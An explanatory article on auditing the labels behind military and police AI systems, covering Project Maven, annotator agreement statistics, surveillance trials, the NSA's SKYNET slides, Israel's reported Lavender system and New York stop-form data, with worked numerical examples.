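The successor to this labelling effort is much larger. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, took over Maven from the Defense Department in 2022. In September 2025 it awarded a labelling contract called Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence, a company founded in 2020 to label sensitive and classified data. The contract is worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. NGA officials call it the government's largest AI labelling project to date, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. The company's chief executive promises "precise, unbiased data labeling" in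 Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*.

Outsiders cannot check that promise yet. When NGA (2024) invited bids, it published the price ceiling and a short description, and put the full request on a classified website. The description lists object detection, tracking, classification and "pattern detection", which it does not define. A pattern might be a row of parked aircraft, which a second annotator could confirm. It might also be a pattern of life, the routine of a person or place observed through surveillance, and labeling that requires someone to decide which routines are normal. No public information shows which of these Sequoia's annotators label.

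### How often the software was wrong about objects

Early Maven software made mistakes that anyone could see. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, the book describes how the software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. This suggests a problem with the choice of training examples, since a model trained on one landscape had learned little about the other.

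The overall accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine cites a report that the first version identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after trials in the Middle East began. Kraus, drawing on Manson, writes that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The tests may have used different footage, and one figure may be the share of detections that were right while the other is the share of objects found. None of these accounts gives the measure used or identifies the people who labelled the test footage, so an auditor has no sound basis for comparing or averaging the figures.

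A correct label can also mislead because of how it is displayed. In an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson says the first system flickered because the software assessed each frame separately, finding an object in one and missing it in the next. The developers also had to choose between marking a person with a box and covering him with a blob that might hide anything on his shoulder, including a weapon.

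### Measuring agreement between annotators

The usual check on labels is to give several annotators the same images and see how often they agree. Simple percentages flatter the annotators when one answer is much more common than the other. If two people mark nearly everyone "unarmed", they will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

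α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same answers had fallen on the cases at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Negative values mean that annotators disagree more than chance would produce.

In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers give yes-or-no answers on ten items and agree on six, so *D*ₒ is 40%. Their 20 answers consist of 14 noes and 6 yeses. Two of those answers drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 44.2%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.10, which means that the observers' agreement on 60% of the items is barely better than chance.

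The table below shows an invented case in which three annotators, A, B and C, label ten men in a drone video as armed (1) or unarmed (0). A and B share the rule of thumb that a man who keeps one arm close to his body is hiding a rifle. C looks only for a visible weapon. Soldiers later search all ten men, so the labels can be checked against what they find.

| Man | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
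|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm close to body | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Annotator A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B never disagree, so their alpha is a perfect 1, but they are wrong about every man they call armed and miss both men who are armed. Adding C, who is right about all ten, lowers alpha. The three split two against one on six men, and each split produces two disagreeing pairs out of three. That makes 12 disagreeing pairs out of 30, so *D*ₒ is 40%. The 30 answers contain 20 zeros and 10 ones, so *D*ₑ is 2 × 20 × 10 / (30 × 29), or 46%. Alpha for all three is therefore about 0.13.

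A project manager who looked only at alpha would remove C. Nassar and colleagues recommend something close to this. They score each annotator by how much alpha changes when that person's labels are left out, on the assumption that the group's shared view is the best available standard. In the invented case, C scores 0.13 − 1, or −0.87, and A and B each score about +0.49. Nassar and colleagues used this kind of score to choose the annotators whose labels would be the test answers, and their detector then did better than it had against the original labels. Part of that gain came from settling real inconsistencies, such as the parked bicycles. But the training and test labels now came from the same like-minded people, so the test would not have revealed a cue that they shared. If the method had been applied to the screeners in the 2010 Uruzgan strike, it might have dropped those who reported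 children.

The assumption is safer for objects, because when people agree that something is a bicycle, it usually is one. But agreement about objects still varies a lot. Researchers commonly treat an agreement score of 0.67 as acceptable and 0.8 as very good. Nassar's four professional annotators averaged 0.88 on footage from ground cameras but only 0.58 on drone footage, and 0.46 for people seen from a drone. Online workers who labelled some of the same drone images scored between 0.09 and 0.37, depending on their experience. If professionals disagree this much about where a person is, high agreement about whether that person is dangerous needs an explanation, and one of the likelier explanations is that the annotators relied on the same cue.

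A low alpha shows that something is wrong with the labels or the instructions. If alpha is high for a category such as "armed", an auditor should still ask for cases in which someone later carried out a search, or try having people who have not seen the earlier notes repeat the annotation.

### Posture in stations and city squares

A civilian surveillance trial shows more clearly how a posture becomes a label. From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London tested software on live camera video at Willesden Green, an Underground station. WIRED reported in 2024, from documents obtained under freedom of information law, that the trial produced more than 44,000 alerts of all kinds. Transport for London wanted the software to detect aggression but did not have enough examples to train it, so the system raised an alert when someone lifted their arms, a posture the documents linked to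 aggressive acts.

Annotators would probably agree almost perfectly on whether someone's arms are raised, and the label "raised arms" would be correct. Renaming it "aggression" introduces errors, because people also raise their arms to wave, stretch or put on a coat. Suppose 100,000 passengers use a station in a week, ten of them become aggressive, and eight of those raise their arms. If one in 200 of the other passengers also does so, the system flags about 508 people, of whom eight (1.6%) are aggressive. If the alert were called "raised arms", staff would at least know what the system had detected. Transport for London said in 2024 that it was considering a second phase.

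Since 2018, police in Mannheim, Germany, have been testing software from a Fraunhofer research institute that reduces passers-by to stick figures and looks for movements such as punches and kicks. Real fights on the cameras were rare, so police officers acted some out for the training data. Because the scenes were scripted, nobody had to guess at intentions when labelling them. But the labels describe acted fights, and actors may swing their arms more widely than real attackers do, or stay in view more. Only tests on ordinary street video, which includes hugs and horseplay, can show how much this matters. Hamburg's police began trying the same software in 2023.

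France authorised a trial of video-analysis software for the 2024 Paris Olympics, and a decree listed eight kinds of event for it to detect. Most were visible events, such as fires, dense crowds, people who had fallen and people moving against the permitted direction. An official evaluation committee found that the software did comparatively well at detecting people in forbidden areas but much worse with abandoned objects, where well over half of the alerts on the national railway's cameras were false. Unlike most of the other categories, "abandoned" depends on where the owner is and whether they mean to come back. The committee also found that the software mistook station furniture and cleaning equipment for luggage, so the definition explains only part of the failure. The trial's legal authority ended in March 2025. The Constitutional Council struck down an extension that April because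 of how parliament had passed it, and the government then put a new extension, to the end of 2027, into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

The evidence so far doesn't show what happened to people once soldiers could see Maven's detections. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published the first attempt to look for an effect on civilian deaths. According to Manson, Maven's software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017, and its first models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage shot there in Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026) compared Airwars' records for the two years before the software arrived and the two years after.

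*Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, reports that Airwars had recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the first period and 153 in the second. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, but with so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

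Other changes at about the same time make the comparison even harder to interpret. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which, The Intercept (2020) explained, removed an earlier requirement of near certainty before a strike. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve attacks, and the military used more contractors. The looser rules already covered about nine months of the "before" period. The "after" period includes months when Maven was not in use, because the operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't exclude those months or compare strikes with and without the software.

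These figures fit Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but they don't show that Maven increased it. They also measure only outcomes, so they don't show why deaths rose. Deaths could have risen because annotators had labelled the training footage badly, because commanders acted too quickly on correct detections, or because of the new rules alone.

A strike in Syria shows why that distinction matters. In October 2019, during the raid that led to the death of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer, was in the vehicle with two friends and told NPR that he was on his way home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon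 has never released the results of a second review. By this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The judgement that it was a threat came later, and a perfect score on a test of vehicle labels would not have prevented it.

Better detection can also protect people. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. Here, too, the software only had to label him correctly as a "person", and someone still had to decide what his presence meant.

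To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would need a record of what Maven displayed for each strike, which category it used and what the operators concluded. Even information about the strikes' outcomes is becoming harder to get. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

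## Checking labels taken from intelligence records

Labels taken from intelligence records are harder to check than labels on video frames, where an annotator in doubt can look at the frame again. They name a role, such as courier or militant, that an analyst worked out from phone data, informants and intercepted calls. The best-documented example is SKYNET, a programme in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two sets of slides about it, an overview with sample data from November 2011 and a technical briefing dated 5 June 2012. Both appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015).

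### How a courier's route became a set of features

An early slide in the overview shows a courier's route "as described by the targets", with days of the week marked on it. Analysts used this description to ask who, according to phone records, had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, who went to or from Peshawar every other Sunday, and whom the traveller called on arrival. Among the people who matched, they looked for "unusual behavior", such as switching phones off often. A later slide lists cues that a computer could measure across the whole country. The first column below comes from that slide, and the other two are inferred.

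| Cue in the overview | What an analyst might suspect | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low use, incoming calls only | A phone kept for receiving orders | The owner has no credit, so relatives do the calling |
| Excessive SIM or handset swapping | Someone avoiding surveillance | The owner changes networks for cheaper calls, or shares a handset |
| Frequent powering down | Someone hiding his movements | Power cuts, an old battery or poor coverage |
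| Overnight trips | Deliveries to a distant contact | Lorry driving, trade or family visits |

The word "excessive" depends on a judgement of how often people normally change SIM cards, and the slide gives no number. The 2012 briefing does include a comparison for travel, in which the known couriers' phones connected to more masts than a typical Pakistani phone did. However, bus drivers' phones also connect to more masts than a typical phone.

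The overview also sets out a procedure for following up leads. Analysts look for common meeting places, list every phone present during a meeting, search for shared contacts and handsets, and then repeat these steps with the phones they find. A person would review the travel reports along the way. But each round starts from the suspects found in the last one, so wrongly suspecting one person early on can lead analysts to suspect a whole circle of acquaintances.

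### Seven known couriers

The 2012 briefing describes an attempt to have a computer find phones that "behave similarly" to "a handful of courier selectors". A selector is an identifier such as a phone number. The search covered about 55 million selectors, all of which had been seen in Pakistan and none outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. The courier selectors were seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities, which the team attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Someone else had provided the seven pairs, and the slides don't record who had identified them or how, so the labels can't be traced to the original judgment.

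The team described each phone by 80 features and tested its models by leaving out one of the seven couriers at a time. It trained each model on the other six, then compared the seventh's score with those of ordinary phones. The first model averaged the six couriers' features and ranked every phone by how close it was to that average. The second was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort the phones by a different selection of features and then vote.

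For ordinary phones, the team drew 100,000 at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. That is reasonable if couriers are rare. With 100 couriers among 55 million phones, a sample of that size would have about a one-in-six chance of including any. The choice of comparison group matters more. In early experiments, the averaging model's false-alarm rate equaled its miss rate at 10% to 20%. The model did "much worse" when the team compared couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region, presumably because those phones were more like the couriers'.

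In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argues that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested its model on the records it trained on. Leaving out one courier at a time avoids the most obvious form of that mistake. Ball's other objection, that there were very few known cases, still applies. If a fixed cut-off catches four couriers out of seven, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would catch is 18% to 90%. The seven may also have belonged to the same networks and copied each other's habits, in which case they provide less information than seven unconnected couriers would. The team also compared several models on the same seven phones, which favours whichever model happens to fit those phones.

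### Labels from the word "courier"

To get more examples, the team searched Anchory, a store of intelligence reports, for those that contained both the word "courier" and the code S2I11. It collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those of phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides don't define "interesting" or say how many phones this added.

A written rule of this kind is a labelling function. It is fast and consistent, and an auditor can read it, unlike an analyst's instinct. But a report that contains the word "courier" may also mention the courier's brother or landlord, or conclude that a suspect is not a courier. An auditor should therefore read a random sample of the matching reports.

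The travel filter causes a subtler problem. Suppose the search finds 200 phones, 20 of which belong to couriers. Ten of the couriers travel a lot, and so do 30 of the other 180 people, who include traders and drivers. The filter keeps these 40 phones, so the share of correct labels rises from 10% to 25%. But it also removes the couriers who stay near home, so the remaining phones all belong to people who travel a lot. A classifier that relies on travel will easily separate these phones from the general population, and a test on them will look excellent even though 30 of the 40 labels are wrong.

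The NSA used one rule with a filter, but later systems combine many rules. This approach is called weak supervision because each source of labels takes little effort to produce and is unreliable. In Snorkel, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the mid-2010s, programmers write labelling functions that each assign a category or no label. The software estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, without using any correctly labelled examples. It then combines the labels, weighted by estimated accuracy, and trains a classifier on the result.

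In its simplest form the estimate works as follows. Write a vote for "courier" as +1 and a vote against as −1. If function *i* is right with probability *aᵢ*, and the functions make their mistakes independently, the average product of two functions' votes is

*Mᵢⱼ* = (2*aᵢ* − 1)(2*aⱼ* − 1).

Three functions give three such averages, which is enough to solve for the three accuracies:

(2*a*₁ − 1)² = *M*₁₂ *M*₁₃ / *M*₂₃.

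The formula can misjudge accuracy when the functions are not independent. Suppose function 1 votes "courier" when a report uses the word, and function 2 does so when analysts have put the phone under surveillance, which they usually do after reading such a report. Each is right 60% of the time, and they agree on 95% of phones. Function 3 uses papers that soldiers found in a safe house, and is right 80% of the time. Then *M*₁₂ is 0.90, while *M*₁₃ and *M*₂₃ are both 0.12. The formula puts the first two functions at 97% accuracy and the third at 56%, so the software would give the analysts' shared hunch a lot of weight and the papers very little. Developers can specify in such software that two functions overlap, but only if they know that both came from the same analysts.

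### Scoring a model against earlier suspicions

The 2012 briefing compares the models on several measures. "Watched" phones here are those that analysts had already selected for surveillance, which the NSA calls "tasked".

| Model | False alarm rate with half the couriers missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Watched phones in top 500 | Watched phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
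| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with labels from reports added | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

With 55 million phones, the first random forest's false alarm rate of 0.18% means about 99,000 people wrongly flagged, if each phone has one owner. The second's rate of 0.008% means 4,400. The slides don't include an estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 100 and each model found half, couriers would make up 50 of the 99,050 people flagged by the first model, or about 0.05%, and 50 of the 4,450 flagged by the second, or 1.1%. One courier in every 89 people flagged might justify a closer look by an analyst who has time to investigate, but it doesn't justify treating any one of the 4,450 as a courier.

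The extra labels lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 1/9.9 to 1/14. To calculate it, the team ranks each left-out courier among the other phones by score, takes the reciprocal of each rank and averages the results. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100, so the best-placed couriers dominate the average. With seven couriers, a mean of 1/9.9 means the reciprocals total about 0.71, and a single phone in second place could contribute 0.5 of that. If that phone slipped to fourth and the other six kept their ranks, the mean would fall to about 1/15, so one phone could account for the whole drop.

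The false alarm rate depends on the middle courier instead. Among 100,000 phones, a rate of 0.18% means that about 180 ordinary phones outrank the middle courier, and 0.008% means that eight do. The slides don't give the seven couriers' real ranks, although the list would fit on one line. Suppose the ranks were 2, 6, 30, 181, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 before the team added the new labels, and 7, 8, 9, 9, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 afterwards. (Two can share a rank because the team tested each courier separately.) These invented ranks reproduce all four published figures, assuming that both measures come from the same 100,000 phones, as the slide's layout suggests. In this example, the middle courier became much easier to find and the two most conspicuous couriers became harder to find.

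The number of watched phones in the top 500 rose from 5 to 21, which the briefing presents as a sign that the team was "on the right track". Twenty-one is far more than chance would produce, but the count measures agreement with analysts' earlier suspicions. The new labels came from reports that analysts had written, and phones in such reports are more likely than others to be under surveillance already. Adding these labels would probably have raised the count even if none of the labelled phones belonged to a courier. It is also unclear from the slides whether the team removed the added phones before counting. If it didn't, some of the 21 may have ranked highly because the model was trained on them.

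The watched people were not all suspected couriers, either. The Intercept noted that the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". On another slide, the team reported that it had "discovered" many unwatched phones with interesting travel patterns. A high-scoring phone thus counted as confirmation of the model if analysts were already watching it and as a discovery if they weren't, so no result on the list could have counted against the model.

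A fairer test would mix high-scoring phones that nobody was already watching with randomly chosen phones that travel just as much, and have investigators check them all without knowing which are which. If the investigators found no more couriers among the high-scoring phones than among the others, the model would have learned only to recognise travellers.

### The journalist at the top of a list

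The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was one that the NSA attributed, with the note "PROB", to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan denied belonging to either group and later sued the US government. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages, so his work took him to many places a courier might go. Letters from bin Laden's compound describe him as a journalist whose documentary al-Qaeda hoped to influence, and bin Laden worried that the Americans might be tracking him.

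Zaidan was probably already a suspect when SKYNET ranked him highly. The slide gives his number in a US database of terrorism suspects, which The Intercept took as a sign that the government already had a file on him. The slides don't contain the evidence for labelling him a suspect. Anyone who scored the model against existing files would have counted his high ranking as a success.

No released document shows that anyone ordered a strike because of a SKYNET score. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and signature strikes were based on patterns of behaviour, but neither fact links a strike to SKYNET. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results.

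### Learning from known members and a mass of strangers

The SKYNET team had a few phones labelled "courier" and millions with no label. Statisticians call learning from such data positive-unlabelled learning. A developer can train a classifier to distinguish labelled cases from unlabelled ones, even though some unlabelled cases also belong to the category. Whether this works depends on how the labelled cases were identified.

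Let *x* be a person's features, let *y* = 1 mean that the person is a militant, and let *s* = 1 mean that analysts have the person on their list of known militants. If the list contains only real militants, then

P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1, *x*) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*).

The classifier learns the left-hand side, the chance of being on the list, but the developer wants the last term, the chance of being a militant. The method assumes that the known militants are typical, meaning that analysts are equally likely to know about every kind of militant. If that holds, the middle term is a constant, so the classifier ranks people correctly, and dividing its score by the constant gives the true probability.

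A classifier trained on a list of known militants can learn what attracts analysts' attention instead of who is likely to be a militant. Suppose 1,000 people often change phones, another 1,000 never do, and each group contains 100 militants. Analysts look out for phone changes, so they have identified 50 militants in the first group and only five in the second. The list therefore includes 5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. The classifier will score people who change phones ten times as high, although both groups contain the same number of militants.

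An auditor can test the assumption that the known cases are typical if some militants were identified another way, such as from a captured payroll. If those people score much lower than those identified through phone surveillance, the assumption is wrong. The equation also assumes that everyone on the list belongs there, and this assumption has drawn the most criticism in the best-known military example.

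### Lavender, as intelligence officers described it

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the Lavender system rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known members of these groups. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

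A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry such as civil defence workers. The source objected that the system would learn to treat features of civilians' communications as signs of militancy, and so would mark other civilians by mistake. If so, a rule of thumb entered the labels through the definition of "Hamas operative". Official definitions can have the same effect. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank as terrorist organisations, and warns that similarly broad definitions in training data would put more civilians at risk, though it doesn't claim to know that Lavender's developers used them.

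Other officers described mistakes that fit this account. The system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

The features Lavender used are less certain. Accounts of it usually mention membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. These examples come from a 2021 book about how to build a "target machine" by Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book doesn't name Lavender, so the examples' use in Lavender is inferred. It is easy to mistake them for documented features of the system. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, writes that Lavender learned from photos and social media connections, which match a list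 that +972 Magazine quotes from the book.

If Lavender did use them, the war would have changed what they meant. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. A change of address may have been a weak sign of militancy in 2022, but after the order it often meant that someone had obeyed it. One of the officers pointed out that phones also changed hands constantly. Unless its developers adjusted for these changes, a model trained on peacetime records would count common wartime behaviour as evidence of militancy across the whole population. Nobody has reported whether they did.

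Lavender's learning method also has to be inferred. In a February 2023 talk, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal analysis by Emelie Andersin, instead describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning from labelled data. Lavender would depend on the known militants being typical only if it used positive-unlabelled learning, but including civil defence workers in the training data would do harm under either method.

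### Where the 10% error figure came from

Lavender's reported error rate of 10% comes from a manual check. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had marked. They judged that it had marked about 90% of them correctly, and the army then approved its general use.

Taken at face value, this means about 3,700 of the 37,000 were marked in error, or roughly 0.16% of Gaza's other residents. SKYNET's first random forest had a similar false alarm rate, 0.18%. The share of marked people who were correctly marked was far higher in Gaza (90%, compared with 0.05% for SKYNET) because the base rate was much higher there.

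The figure is weak evidence of accuracy, though. The staff were checking for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. +972 Magazine itself switches between the two, first reporting 90% accuracy on affiliation and later saying that 10% were not in the military wing at all. If the staff checked 300 people and confirmed 270 as affiliated, but 30 of those 270 were police or civil defence workers, the error rate would be 10% for affiliation and 20% for membership of the military wing. The staff also presumably worked from the same kinds of intelligence record that fed the system, so their verdicts can't serve as independent ground truth.

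The threshold also changed, according to a senior officer whom the article calls B., who said that on days without enough targets they "attacked at a lower threshold". B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark civil defence staff and police officers. An error rate measured at one threshold doesn't hold at a lower one. If the 20,000 highest-rated people were 90% militants and the next 17,000 only 70%, marking all 37,000 would produce 7,100 errors, or 19%.

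Once the army had approved the system, officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed wings have no female members. This check would catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male paramedic or a man carrying his brother's old phone. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

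Some of the officers defended the tool. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, a Unit 8200 commander said a similar tool had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. These are serious arguments for using a model to find leads, but they don't establish whether the labels were right, because the same army decided who counted as a commander.

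### The military's denial, and evidence since 2024

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

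Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A database can hold scores that another program has produced, and a directive that requires a full check doesn't show that officers carried one out. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The flat denial of any predictive system is harder to reconcile with the February 2023 talk, in which a serving officer described one. The denial could still be accurate if the military had stopped using that tool, or doesn't regard a similarity score as a prediction. An auditor should record that the talk documents the earlier tool, that one anonymous source reported the civil defence workers in the training data, and that the whole account is disputed.

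Work since then has added more testimony and argument than evidence about the labels. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes Lavender as learning from "a few actually confirmed cases of militants". He cites journalists' investigations for the data Lavender draws on, so the interview is not an independent source. The word "confirmed" is also hard to reconcile with what the member of the training team told +972 Magazine. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) introduce their documentary, which is based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles, so it partly overlaps with the 2024 reporting.

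Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, adds a possible reason for the falling threshold. Ben Daniel cites a newspaper account that, two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the missing targets. The figures show how fast the number of targets grew, but they include buildings as well as people and don't show how many came from Lavender.

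In October 2026, the military responded to the film by denying that it had let AI select targets or had ignored the outcomes of strikes (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). If the military investigated who died in each strike without relying on Lavender's ratings, its findings, which it has not published, could serve as reference outcomes for testing the labels.

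## Checking labels taken from police records

Police files often contain outcomes that somebody checked, which the records behind SKYNET and Lavender lacked. An officer who searches a man for a gun finds one or doesn't, and writes down the result. But the files cover only the people whom officers chose to search, so stop and arrest records reflect where officers looked as well as what people did.

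Suppose that one pedestrian in 20 carries drugs on each of two streets. Officers search 400 people on the first street and make 20 arrests, and search 20 people on the second and make one. A developer who counts arrests will conclude that the first street has 20 times as much drug crime. The hit rate, the share of searches that find drugs, is 5% on both streets, which shows that they are alike, but nobody can calculate it unless the police also recorded the searches that found nothing.

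Arrest figures can change this much without a matching change in behaviour. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation on predictive algorithms, reports that after New York's police began to concentrate on minor offences, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Such arrests by the officers who patrol public housing rose from none to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. It is unlikely that New Yorkers smoked 21 times as much marijuana, or that they stopped smoking it in the subway and started smoking it in public housing.

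### What officers ticked on New York's stop forms

New York police officers who stopped someone on suspicion had to fill in a form called the UF-250. They ticked their reasons from a list that included "furtive movements", "suspicious bulge", "changed direction" and "acting as lookout", a term the Uruzgan drone crew also used. The form thus recorded officers' rules of thumb in a standard format. It also recorded whether they found a weapon, and this reference outcome makes it possible to test the rules.

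In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Goel, Rao and Shroff analysed 2.9 million stops from 2008 to 2012, focusing on the 760,502 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon. They measured whether the officer found a weapon rather than whether the officer made an arrest, because officers have more discretion over whom they arrest.

They then estimated how likely each stop was to produce a weapon, using only what the officer could have known before stepping in. They used a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each input and converts the total into a probability. The inputs included the reasons ticked, the time, the precinct, the suspect's build, age, sex and race, and the share of nearby stops that had produced a weapon the year before. Including combinations of every pair of inputs, the model had 7,705 variables. They trained it on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010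 and tested it on 288,158 from the next two years. Given one stop that produced a weapon and one that didn't, the model gave the first a higher probability 83% of the time.

Officers found a weapon in 3% of the later stops. The estimated chance of finding one had been below 1% in 43% of those stops. Most of the weapons were knives, and about one in eight was a gun. Officers found weapons on 11% of white suspects, 3.6% of Hispanic suspects and 2.5% of black suspects. Much of this gap came from where the stops happened, since officers stopped people on the weakest evidence in high-crime, mostly minority areas, especially in public housing. But location did not explain the whole gap. When the researchers changed only the race of each black suspect to white in the model, the estimated rate of finding a weapon rose from 2.5% to 3.8%.

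Goel and colleagues fitted a smaller model to see which reasons mattered. It used only the precinct, the type of location and 18 of the reasons, and did not allow negative weights. Thirteen of the 18 reasons received a weight of zero. The weights determine the last column of the table.

| Reason ticked | Weight | Odds of a weapon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 2.6 | 13 |
| Sights and sounds of criminal activity | 0.8 | 2.2 |
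| Suspicious bulge | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Ongoing investigation | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Witness report | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The other 13, including furtive movements | 0 | 1 |

If the chance of a weapon would otherwise be 1%, a suspicious object raises it to about 12% and a suspicious bulge to 1.8%. "Furtive movements" leaves it at 1%. So some of the officers' rules help predict weapons, and these tend to describe something physical rather than how a person behaves.

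Everyone in the data had already been stopped, so a zero in the table means only that the ticked reason did not help predict which of them had a weapon. Furtive people may still carry weapons more often than passers-by in general, but the forms contain no data on people who were not stopped. "High crime area" may have scored zero because the model already included the precinct. Officers also filled in the form after the stop. An officer who had just found a knife would have had good cause to remember a suspicious object, which would make that reason look more predictive than it was.

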